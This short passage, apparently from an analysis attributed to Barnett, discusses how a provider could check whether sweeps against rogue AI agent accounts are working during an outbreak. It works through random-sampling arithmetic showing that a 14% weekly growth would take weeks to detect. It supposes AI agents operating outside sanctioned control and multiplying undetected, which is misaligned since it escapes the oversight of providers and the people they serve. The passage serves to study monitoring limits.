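The conditions can change during an outbreak, and Barnett warns that a point of no return may pass without reliable warning. In principle, a provider could check whether its sweeps were working by estimating the number of rogue accounts just before each one. It would need to base the estimate on a random sample of accounts, because the number the detector catches could fall if the detector was getting worse, even if there were just as many rogue accounts.

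Even this check is slow when rogue agents are rare. Suppose reviewers thoroughly examined 100,000 random accounts each time and recognised every rogue agent. They would expect to find about 10 before the first sweep. If the population were growing by 14% a week, they would expect about 11 a week later, a difference that could easily be chance. After eight weeks they would expect about 28, which would be clear evidence of growth, but by then the population would have nearly tripled.
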